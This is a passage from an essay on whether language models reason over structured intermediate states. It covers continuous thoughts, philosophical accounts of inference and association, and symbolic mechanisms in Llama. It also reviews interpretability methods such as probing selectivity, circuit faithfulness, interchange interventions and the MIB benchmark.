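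Later tests give less support to larger claims about such mixtures. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) examined "soft thinking", in which a model without special training receives a weighted average of several word embeddings. The model mostly continued from the word with the greatest weight and ignored the others. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing the continuous thoughts of Coconut models had little effect on their answers, while disturbing written steps had more. The Coconut models also relied on accidental patterns in the data. The construction proves that reasoning with mixtures is possible, and there is evidence that small models can learn it for one type of problem. Neither shows that large models reason this way when they use ordinary activations.

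### One conclusion or several

Only one of the two kinds of mixture here conflicts with discrete conclusions. In the search above, A, B and C are all reachable, so a vector that contains all of them holds three true conclusions, which could appear in a thought log as separate entries. The graded beliefs that Shai and colleagues found in their networks do conflict with discrete conclusions, because only one of the options can be true.

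The J-space experiments suggest that large models sometimes settle on one of several incompatible options early. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two countries, with weights α and 1 − α, and put the result in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [mixture]." They tested 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly as α increased. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Even when the mixture was most ambiguous, the middle-layer activations mostly favoured one country in any given sentence. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind because, in their theory, a similar all-or-nothing switch occurs when information enters consciousness.

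An activation can hold two compatible contents at once. When researchers told a model to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while it copied a sentence, both often appeared at the same token, at about the rate expected if they were independent. When they asked it to think about fruit and do a calculation, the two rarely appeared together. Of the tokens where fruit or the calculation's result was among the ten strongest words, only 9% had both, compared with 29% in a control. The model seems to have a limited ability to calculate while doing something else, which would also make a wide parallel search difficult.

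The swaps with spiders and countries favour discrete conclusions, the belief-state experiments favour graded mixtures, and continuous thoughts show that a trained model can hold several conclusions at once. These results come from different tasks. The experiment with mixed countries also changed an input word rather than something the model had inferred, so it leaves open whether a model commits in the same way to a conclusion in the middle of its reasoning.

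A two-step question with an ambiguous first step could help show whether a model settles on one intermediate conclusion or carries several. Oregon and Maine each have a Portland, so "the capital of the state containing Portland" could lead to Salem or Augusta. If the model settles on Oregon or Maine, its activations across many phrasings should cluster around one or the other, and gradually replacing one representation with the other should change the answer abruptly. If it carries both through the second step, Salem and Augusta should both become active in later layers of the same run, and removing the representation of Oregon should eliminate Salem but leave Augusta. The final probabilities of the two capitals wouldn't be enough to distinguish these cases, since a model could settle on Oregon and still assign some probability to Augusta in its output.

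The same approach works for continuous thoughts. In the small network above, subtracting B from the first thought should not affect the answer, because B leads only to D. Subtracting C should prevent the model from reaching F by the third thought, because it would have to find C again from A and would get only as far as E. If the two subtractions affect the answer equally, or not at all, the vector may contain B and C in a form a probe can read, but the model isn't using them as separate branches of a search.

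## Whether the steps depend on the structure of the states

A model could represent "Dallas is in Texas" with separable parts for the city, the state and the relation, and still move from it to "Austin" by learned association, as people often do when "salt" makes them think of "pepper". The structure of the representation would then play no part in the step. So defenders of symbolic structure also have to show that a model takes its steps because of that structure.

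### Two ways to the same thought

The philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential Transitions*, describe the simplest kind of step that they would count as an inference. They call it a bare inferential transition. It can be fast and unconscious, and the thinker needn't endorse it. A step from state A to state B qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are discursive, which means that they have distinct parts, as sentences do.
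2. The system's architecture contains a rule that A and B fit because of how their parts are arranged.
3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

To explain the first condition, they compare the sentence "Bananas are often yellow" with a picture of a yellow banana. There is a right way to divide the sentence into meaningful parts, whereas we can cut up the picture anywhere and each piece will still show something. The second condition requires a logical rule, which ignores what the sentences are about except for words such as "if", "and" and "not". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Non-Inferential Transitions*, give this one:

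F(x)
If F(x), then G(x)
Therefore G(x)

Let x be Dallas, F mean "is in Texas", and G mean "has Austin as its state capital". Someone who believes that Dallas is in Texas, and that if Dallas is in Texas then its state capital is Austin, can use the rule to conclude that Dallas's state capital is Austin.

Someone else might prepare for a geography quiz by repeating "Dallas is in Texas, its state capital is Austin" a hundred times, until the first half of the line makes them think of the second. They start and finish with the same thoughts as the person who used the rule, in the same words, but the form of the thoughts didn't matter, because repetition would have linked any two lines in the same way.

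The rule works equally well for a town that neither person has heard of, once they accept the two premises about it, while the association works only for Dallas, or perhaps for things that resemble it. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, the person who used the rule would give up the second premise and stop concluding "Austin". For the other person, "Austin" would keep coming to mind until they had often enough met one half of the line without the other, a gradual weakening that psychologists call extinction.

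Reverberi and colleagues separated the two kinds of step in another way, in an experiment on people that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss. Participants saw a statement of the form "if p then q", then saw p for only 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images. Seeing p made them quicker to process q, but briefly seeing q didn't help them process p. An association between p and q would normally work in both directions, so the result suggests their minds had applied the rule.

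Some steps are neither associations nor inferences. A designer could build a machine that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". If no amount of conditioning could change this step, it wouldn't be an association. It also wouldn't be a logical inference, because the rule is about rain rather than logical form. A language model might contain thousands of rules like this.

### More and less demanding accounts of inference

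The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker infers a conclusion only if they also take the premises to support it. The blog post *4. Inference and Experience* points out that a mind might otherwise move "blankly" from P and "if P then Q" to Q without registering any connection between them. Boghossian connects this requirement with responsibility, since we blame people for reasoning badly but not for what happens to come to mind. Studying a language model's activations could hardly settle whether it takes one thing to support another until somebody explains what that would involve in a network.

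Cameron Buckner requires less, because he wants an account that covers animals and infants. He describes lions that have learned to attack giraffes caught in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes can't kick properly. A lioness judges that the scene resembles earlier successful hunts. Buckner counts this judgement as a simple inference, and he considers inference in general a refined kind of association. Millière and Buckner explain that a language model would reason in this minimal sense if its steps followed general procedures that are sensitive to structure, rather than memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. This doesn't require logical procedures or states that resemble sentences.

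### The argument that language models only associate

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager 2026) argues that if language models think at all, their thinking is probably only associative. It assumes for the sake of argument that the models have mental states that represent the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) defends the assumption that the models represent the world, but leaves open whether they have beliefs and desires.

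Their argument is based on what can change a step. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it, and reasons can't, then it is probably an association. They consider four ways to change what a trained model does:

| Method | Example | How they classify it |
|---|---|---|
| More training on text | A model that learned "sleep furiously" reads all of Wikipedia and switches to "sleep peacefully" | Extinction |
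| Training on human ratings | Low scores stop a model from replying "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Changing a setting | A higher "temperature" makes the choice of words more random | Not a direct change to the step |
| Chatting | A user writes that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a change by reasons |

Chatting is the difficult case, because a model seems able to respond to a reason given in a chat. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that models can pick up patterns from a prompt in a way that doesn't look much like associative learning. For example, a model that reads that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can answer that 4 goes with 9. But chatting doesn't change the model's weights, which is where Gottlieb and colleagues think its beliefs are. They conclude that a model can't acquire a new belief from a chat. On the main theories of acting for a reason, the thinker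 has to believe the reason, so they argue that the user's statement can't be the model's reason for anything.

They also consider whether a message could rationally change the model's steps by redirecting its attention. On the theory they discuss, a shift of attention is rational only if it results from an inference, so to tell whether the shift is rational, we would already need to know whether the model makes inferences.

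Evidence about models' internals plays a smaller role in the argument. Gottlieb and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that transformers don't bind values to variables and have only limited systematicity. They also cite the philosopher Colin Klein, who argues that language models represent structure but probably don't use structured representations. Without discursive states, a model couldn't make bare inferential transitions. But they note that finding such states wouldn't prove them wrong, because a model could still associate one structured state with another.

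### Is this a fair test for a trained network?

Gottlieb and colleagues infer too much from the fact that chatting doesn't change the weights. They count currently active judgements as thoughts. They cite Chalmers for the claim that lasting beliefs are in the weights, and he places active beliefs in the activations. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting beliefs, but if we tell them that a meeting is cancelled, they can still conclude that they needn't leave the house. The cancellation is their reason for staying home, even if they forget it within minutes. It's hard to see why a judgement that lasts only as long as a conversation couldn't be a model's reason too.

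A sensible reply in a chat is still weak evidence of inference. The model may have learned from its training text that people rarely describe Baltimore as a Texan city after writing "Baltimore is not in Texas".

Their treatment of training has a more serious problem. Suppose engineers trained a network until it applied the rule about F and G perfectly to any subject. They could change this behaviour only by further training, which would count as extinction or counterconditioning, or by altering the network directly, which wouldn't count. The test would therefore classify the network's steps as associations. It seems bound to give this result for any network that learns by gradual adjustment and has fixed weights when people use it. The test classifies a step by how we can change it, although the same kind of training can produce very different mechanisms.

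Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that they claim only that the steps are probably associative, and that they treat their test as evidence rather than a definition. That is reasonable while nobody can examine the mechanism, but direct evidence about how a model gets from one state to the next should count for more than the test. Anyone who accepts Buckner's account could also agree that language models only associate and still hold that they infer.

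### How Llama completes a pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such a mechanism in Llama3-70B. They gave it patterns of random words, with two complete examples and a third that lacked its last word:

cat dog cat
oil pig oil
sun cup …

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "sun". In other prompts it was ABB, and the answer was the second word. Llama got 95% of these problems right. Because the words are random, associations between them don't help. The researchers found three types of attention head that together produce the answer:

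| Type of head | Layers | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | At the second "cat", it attends to the first one and records its place in the example, so the word now counts as an A. It does the same for "oil". |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | At the end of the prompt, it attends to the last word of both complete examples, finds an A each time, and predicts another A. |
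| Retrieval | Late | It finds the word that has the role of A in the third line, and copies "sun". |

To test whether a head carries a role or a word, they used pairs of prompts like these, which we shorten to one complete example each:

| Prompt | Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| cat dog cat, sun cup … | ABA | sun |
| dog cat cat, cup sun … | ABB | sun |

Both complete examples end in "cat" and both answers are "sun", but the roles differ. The researchers copied activations from the second prompt into the first. The model should still favour "sun" if the activations carried only words, but shift towards "cup", the wrong answer to both prompts, if they carried the role B. Copying the activations of the early and middle heads shifted the model towards "cup". For the late heads, the researchers kept the pattern the same and swapped the two words in the unfinished line. The answer shifted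 with the words, as expected if these heads carry the words themselves.

They also removed heads of each type, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to get the same result. The middle heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, which continue a sequence of words that has already appeared in the text. So Llama seems to do something more abstract than repeating earlier text.

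This is good evidence that the steps depend on the relations between the words. It doesn't show that Llama makes bare inferential transitions, since ABA is a rule about sequences, not logic, and "cat dog cat" is neither true nor false. The roles aren't perfectly abstract either. The outputs of the early and middle heads were similar mainly when the roles matched, but they also contained traces of the particular words, so Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as approximate.

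### When a network learns the rule and when it learns the words

Llama's developers trained it on an enormous variety of text. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern, with one complete example and one unfinished one, to find out what makes a network learn such a mechanism.

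They measured how strongly the networks relied on roles by changing the activation at the last word of the complete example. For each layer, they averaged this activation over many ABA prompts, then over many ABB prompts. To turn an A into a B, they subtracted the first average and added the second:

new activation = old activation − average for A + average for B

The words in the prompt stayed the same. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the answer the other pattern requires.

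In one experiment, Li and Webb varied how much a word revealed about its role, from a case where every word could be an A or a B to one where half the words were always A and half were always B. In the second case, a network could learn that "cat" in third place means "repeat the first word of the unfinished line", while "dog" in third place means "repeat the second", without comparing two words.

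Accuracy on ordinary test problems was close to perfect at every level of bias, but the flip rate fell from 98% with no bias to almost zero with complete bias. Li and Webb also reversed the roles, so that words that had always been A now appeared as B. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words did well on this test after unbiased training but failed after completely biased training. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed at every level of bias, so even completely biased training didn't always lead to the shortcut.

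These networks count against the test that Gottlieb and colleagues propose. Gradual adjustment of the weights produced all of them, and further adjustment could change any of them, so the test would classify them all as associative. Yet some relied on particular words and others on the relations between words.

More varied training generally led to higher flip rates. When networks trained on two patterns, the flip rate was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% for 100 words, and close to 100% for 500 or more. At 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%. Networks with small vocabularies also developed high flip rates if training continued long after they became accurate. Li and Webb measured the other rates when a network first reached 95% accuracy, so a low rate may reflect an early stage of training rather than a permanent limit.

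Attention was unnecessary. A plain network of MLP layers, which received all the words at once, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though Li and Webb don't know how. Their transformers had symbol abstraction heads but lacked Llama's other two types. The transformers gradually rotated the activation at the end of the prompt until the right word was in the position that determines the output, rather than retrieving a word. Two networks can evidently make the same structure-sensitive step by different processes.

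### Circuits for variables and syllogisms

Computer programs are a purer example of steps that depend on form. If a program contains the lines a = 7, b = a and c = b, we find the value of c by following the chain back to 7, and the same method works with other names and numbers. Millière and Buckner describe work from 2025 in which Yiwei Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on such programs. The transformer first learned shallow rules tied to particular contents, and later learned a general procedure in which attention heads passed information along the chain. Interventions confirmed that the procedure depended on the structure of the program and not on the specific variables or values. This weakens the older evidence that transformers don't bind variables, though the network was trained only on these programs.

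Syllogisms are closer to ordinary reasoning. This one is valid, but its conclusion is absurd:

Everything with wheels can fly.
Bicycles have wheels.
So bicycles can fly.

This one has a believable conclusion but isn't valid, because the pets might all be dogs:

All cats are animals.
Some animals are pets.
So some cats are pets.

According to Millière and Buckner, G. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can form a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of content. But world knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override the circuit, especially when the conclusion conflicts with that knowledge. Such a model might contain a general procedure and still reject the argument about bicycles.

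### What errors on familiar and unfamiliar content show

People's accuracy on a logical problem can depend on its subject, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, people are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they believe the conclusion. In the Wason selection task, people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule, and they do much better when the rule is about under-age drinking than when it's about letters and numbers. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models on these two tasks and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models were also less confident on problems that take people longer.

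An early version of this work appeared in 2022, so its models are several generations old, and the effects may be much smaller now. Millière and Buckner report that the best models do almost perfectly on various logic tests, but that models that can solve advanced maths problems have still failed on variations of the old question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. High scores don't show that the steps depend on the structure of the states, because Li and Webb's networks got nearly every ordinary problem right without using roles.

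Content effects also don't show that a general rule is absent. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a mind can contain a rule it seldom follows, as long as the rule describes what the mind would do if nothing interfered. This makes their claim hard to test by counting errors, because any error could be attributed to either association or interference.

There are at least two explanations of how content gets in, and evidence about mechanisms could help decide between them. Yang and colleagues suggest that content leaks into the variables because the heads retain some information about particular words. The syllogism work suggests instead that a sound procedure competes with stored knowledge. Removing that knowledge should restore the valid answer if the second explanation is right, but the answer should stay wrong if the first is right, because the procedure would still be using variables that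 contain content.

### Why a successful edit doesn't prove a general rule

The DISCOVER edits to GPT-OSS are good evidence that the model uses separate parts of a structured state, but not that it applies one rule to every case.

Two networks could both add single digits, one by a general procedure and the other by storing a separate answer for each of the 100 possible pairs. If we give both of them 3 + 4 and then replace the 3 in their activations with an 8, both answers change from 7 to 12. Both networks keep the first number separate from the second and use it correctly, but only one has a general rule for addition.

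The Othello network seems to be between these extremes. When its representation of the board is edited, its moves change to match, but Millière and Buckner report that later work found a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules inside it, much like the heuristics for arithmetic in Llama.

The flip rate has the same limitation, although in the larger experiments it rules out a list of memorised prompts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 10,000⁴ = 10¹⁶ ways to choose the four words of a problem, and the networks in Li and Webb's comparison of vocabularies were trained on only two million prompts. A network could still have one small rule for each word, so they also needed the test with reversed roles.

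A similar experiment could look for the rule about F and G in a language model. Researchers would first train it on conditionals with invented words, such as "if a thing is blick, it is dax". Half the invented adjectives would appear only after "if", and half only in the second part. They would then test three things:

| Test | Result if there is one general rule | Result if there are many rules about particular contents |
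|---|---|---|
| Reverse the roles of the invented words | The model still draws the right conclusions | It often makes mistakes |
| Exchange the two parts of a conditional in the activations | The conclusion changes to match, even for words in new roles | The conclusion changes to match only for familiar combinations |
| Retrain the model to reject valid conclusions about the weather | It also rejects them for other subjects | The change mostly affects the weather |

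Each test needs a control. The model should not conclude "it is blick" from "if it is blick, it is dax" and "it is dax", since that would suggest it merely links the two words. In the last test, the model should still accept other kinds of valid argument, such as "P or Q, and not P, so Q". Otherwise the retraining may have made it reject everything.

Gottlieb and colleagues would classify the retraining test's method as extinction or counterconditioning. But the test measures how far the change spreads, which is better evidence about the step than the fact that training can change it.

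## How state accounts and process accounts are tested

Suppose a network adds three numbers. One researcher finds activations from which a probe can read the sum of the first two. Another finds a circuit that produces the right total, without saying what any part represents. Both findings could be correct, and it isn't obvious which explains the network better. People who disagree about states and processes therefore also disagree about what would show that one explanation is better. Researchers have separate tests for states and for circuits, and one kind of test that covers both, but recent results suggest that a wrong explanation can pass even this test.

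### What a probe's accuracy can establish

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Good enough equipment could make this possible, but the pond still wouldn't represent the word. Similarly, a probe's accuracy is evidence only that an activation carries information. The philosophical theories they cite also require that the model uses the information and that the activation can misrepresent something. For example, if a model wrongly places Tulsa in Texas, its Texas activation should appear when it reads "Tulsa", and it should answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of Tulsa's state.

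Some of that accuracy may come from the probe itself, because a probe with many adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Others had compared probes to thermometers, but they compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. A control task keeps the inputs and replaces the labels with random ones. If the real task is to name each word's part of speech, for instance, the control task gives every word an arbitrary part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. The probe's selectivity is

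selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of only 3 points, so it could probably have learned almost any labels. If it scored 60% on the control task, its selectivity would be 35 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were more selective on parts of speech than small neural networks of similar accuracy. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. When selectivity is low, we can't tell whether they do.

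Selectivity can also mislead. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. If a word always has the same random label, activations that make the word easy to identify also make its label easier to learn. This conflicts with the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn the random labels.

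A control works best when it targets a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into another run will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. A probe that used only position would score just as well on the shuffled labels, but all 50 probes in the main comparison did better on the real ones. The average gain was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

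Researchers can also test a probe on cases unlike its training data, but they have to choose the right ones. Friedman and Duede cite work by Bürger and colleagues that may explain why one truth probe failed on negated sentences. Bürger and colleagues found two directions in activation space that are related to truth. One separates true from false statements in general, while the other also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. As a simplified example, suppose every statement scores +1 or −1 on each direction, and the two scores agree for affirmative statements but have opposite signs for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements might use the sum of the scores, which is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. For negated statements the sum is always 0. Affirmative statements about new topics wouldn't reveal this problem. (McCoy and colleagues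 ran a stricter test of this kind when they left out certain pairs of words and roles before fitting their formula.)

Probe results don't show that the model uses the information the probe reads, as the base-digit networks of Darade and Thorat illustrate. Interventions can test this, but an artificial change may produce an activation unlike any the model normally has, and that alone might make the model behave strangely. One precaution is to copy in an activation from a real run on another input.

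### How much of the behaviour a circuit recovers

Someone who proposes a circuit claims that the rest of the network matters little for the task. To check this, researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else, which means replacing its activations with ones that don't help with the task. For the Dallas question, the replacements could come from the same question about Oakland, whose state capital is Sacramento. Let m be the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define circuit faithfulness as

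f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m(N) is the difference for the whole network, m(C) is the difference with only the circuit C intact, and m(∅) is the difference with everything replaced. Suppose the whole network favours Austin by 6 points, the circuit favours it by 4, and the network with everything replaced favours Sacramento by 4. Then

f = [4 − (−4)] / [6 − (−4)] = 8/10 = 0.8

The circuit recovers 80% of the difference that the original activations make. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the researchers leave out components that work against the right answer.

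The prompt that supplies the replacements affects which components are included in the circuit. A component that only detects that the question asks for a capital has the same output for Dallas and Oakland, so replacing that output changes nothing. The resulting circuit explains why the model prefers Austin to Sacramento, but not why it names a capital.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. If two attention heads can each supply Texas on their own, a circuit with only one of them would have a faithfulness of about 1. To find the omission, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole network. If they remove the head that the circuit includes, the circuit fails but the network still answers "Austin" using the other head. A circuit is complete if it behaves like the network after any such removal. An incomplete circuit might leave out the direct path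 from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example.

Circuits should also be minimal, with no unnecessary components. Without this requirement, the whole network would count as a perfect circuit for everything it does. However, a backup head looks unnecessary as long as the head it backs up works. One solution is to keep a component if removing it makes a difference once some other part of the circuit is gone.

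### Swapping an intermediate sum

A circuit can meet all these requirements without anyone knowing what its parts represent. Causal abstraction is more demanding because a researcher must write down an algorithm and propose which activations correspond to each of its variables. If the proposal is right, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention.

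For our network that adds three numbers, the algorithm might be (a + b) + c, with a + b as its intermediate variable. The test goes like this:

1. Choose two inputs, such as 2 + 3 + 4 and 6 + 1 + 5. The intermediate variable is 5 for the first and 7 for the second.
2. Run the network on 6 + 1 + 5 and record the activations that supposedly represent a + b.
3. Run it on 2 + 3 + 4, but replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones.
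4. Make the same change in the algorithm. Replacing 5 with 7 gives 7 + 4 = 11.
5. Check whether the network also outputs 11.

If it doesn't, the actual output may indicate what the activations contain:

| What the network takes from the copied activations | Output |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| b + c | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Only a | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| Only b | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| The final total | 12 |
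| Nothing | 9 |

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

This experiment tests a state claim and a process claim together, because the prediction of 11 depends both on the activations representing a + b and on later layers adding c to whatever is represented there. A probe could support the state claim even if the later layers did something else. Finding a circuit could show that these activations matter without showing that they represent a sum.

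The test can still fail to distinguish two algorithms. If the activations contained a and b separately, and the network added all three numbers later, it would also output 11. The researcher could then swap smaller parts of the activations. If swapping one part changes only a, the output should be 13.

Often no single neuron corresponds to the variable. Suppose two neurons have activations of 4 and 1 for the first input, and 6 and 1 for the second. Neither activation equals a + b, but their sum does, at 5 for the first input and 7 for the second. To swap only the sum, we describe each pair by its sum and difference, which gives (5, 3) and (7, 5). Replacing the 5 in the first pair with 7 gives (7, 3), which corresponds to activations of 5 and 2. Distributed alignment search (DAS), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns such linear coordinates in networks with thousands of neurons.

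### A small network with thousands of explanations

A test is useful only if most wrong explanations fail it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check nearly every candidate. It had two hidden layers with three neurons each, and it computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, for example:

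(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)
(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

The researchers first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could label the neurons in each circuit with logical operations in about 536 ways that fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started from algorithms and looked for matching activations. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed the interchange test perfectly, with 159 different mappings in total.

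When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping to an algorithm. Training a network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

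Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they find the same algorithm in different neurons. This seems too strict, because a network can compute the same thing in two places. Their finding that two different algorithms can fit the same network is more worrying, although XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, so few tests could expose a wrong algorithm. An algorithm for adding three numbers would be tested more thoroughly, because the network would have to match its prediction for every pair of inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from their small networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

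One response they discuss is to require an explanation to account for more of the network, including a causal reason for leaving a component out. Another is to combine several kinds of evidence. Preferring the smallest circuit probably isn't enough, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron. Researchers could also accept several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic quantities but predict the same results.

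The strength of that last response depends on what the explanation is for. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues objected that interventions can activate dormant pathways, which the network doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent its mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that an explanation found with DAS can still be useful for predicting and controlling the network. This is a good defence for an engineer who wants to change the output, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the network really used Texas as an intermediate step.

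### Maps that do the computation themselves

DAS looks for a variable in weighted sums of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs the task if there is no limit on the map.

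The network that adds three numbers shows roughly why. Suppose every input produces a different activation, so the activation determines a, b and c. A powerful enough map can decode the three numbers, calculate a + b, and store the sum as a new coordinate. The researcher then replaces this coordinate with its value from another run, and the reverse map turns the result back into an activation. If some activation makes the network output 11, the reverse map can produce that activation. The network then passes the test even if it never adds a and b, because the map has added them.

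The proof also assumes a countable set of possible inputs, an activation at every layer for each possible output, and a network whose layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. They tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to", which should continue with "Anna". The algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order in which the names appeared. With complex maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

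This is the craftsperson problem again, except that the map now changes the network's behaviour as well as reading its activations. Linear maps did better. Their accuracy came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. But their interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task. Restricting researchers to linear maps could also hide real variables that a model encodes non-linearly, and the helix that models use for numbers may be such a code.

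It also helps to test a map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map with one set of names and tested it with another, interchange accuracy was low. A map that had captured a general variable for the order of the names should have worked with any names. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, much as a control task tests a probe on random labels. If the map succeeds there, success on the trained network is weak evidence. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

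### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) lets researchers compare the many methods and scores on the same tasks, using four open-weight language models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks include sentences with two names, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues keep part of the test data private so that nobody can tune a method to it.

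One track compares methods for finding circuits. Each method produces circuits of various sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against size and calculate two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and it is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and it is lower for circuits that behave like the model. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size, its CMD would be 0.1. A faithfulness of 1.3 would improve the CPR but worsen the CMD, because the circuit would favour the right answer more strongly than the model does.

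Methods based on edge attribution patching (EAP) did well. EAP uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, because testing every connection separately takes too long in a large model. A refinement called integrated gradients makes the estimate in several small steps, applied either to the inputs or to the activations. The table shows CMD scores for some methods, where 0 is best:

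| Method | Names (GPT-2) | Arithmetic (Llama) | Easy science (Llama) | Harder science (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Similarity between components, without interventions | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

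The version that applies integrated gradients to inputs did best on average across both scores, though not in every column. The best methods come close to a perfect score on the names and the sums, but not on the science questions. The scores measure only the circuits' size and behaviour, so they don't show that a person could understand the circuits.

The other track compares methods for locating variables with interchange interventions. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose one question has options A to D, and the fourth is right. Another has options W to Z, and the second is right. If we copy the position from the second question into the first, the model should answer "B", but if we copy the letter, it should answer "X".

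The results below are for Llama-3.1 and show average interchange accuracy in per cent. The methods in the second and third columns learn which neurons or sparse-autoencoder features to swap:

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Position of the right option | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
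| Carried digit in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The carried digit was the hardest to find. In one test, Mueller and colleagues copied it from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, into 17 + 25, where 7 + 5 carries a one. A model that carries digits in the usual way should then output 32 instead of 42. They found only faint signs of this in Llama and none above chance in Gemma-2. This fits the evidence that Llama adds with many rules about ranges and last digits, but the carried digit may also exist in a non-linear form that the methods couldn't find.

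Later methods improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team got the strongest CPR results by combining the scores of several existing methods. Another did especially well on CMD by discarding connections whose effect changed between samples of the data. The best method depended on the metric, so there was no overall winner.

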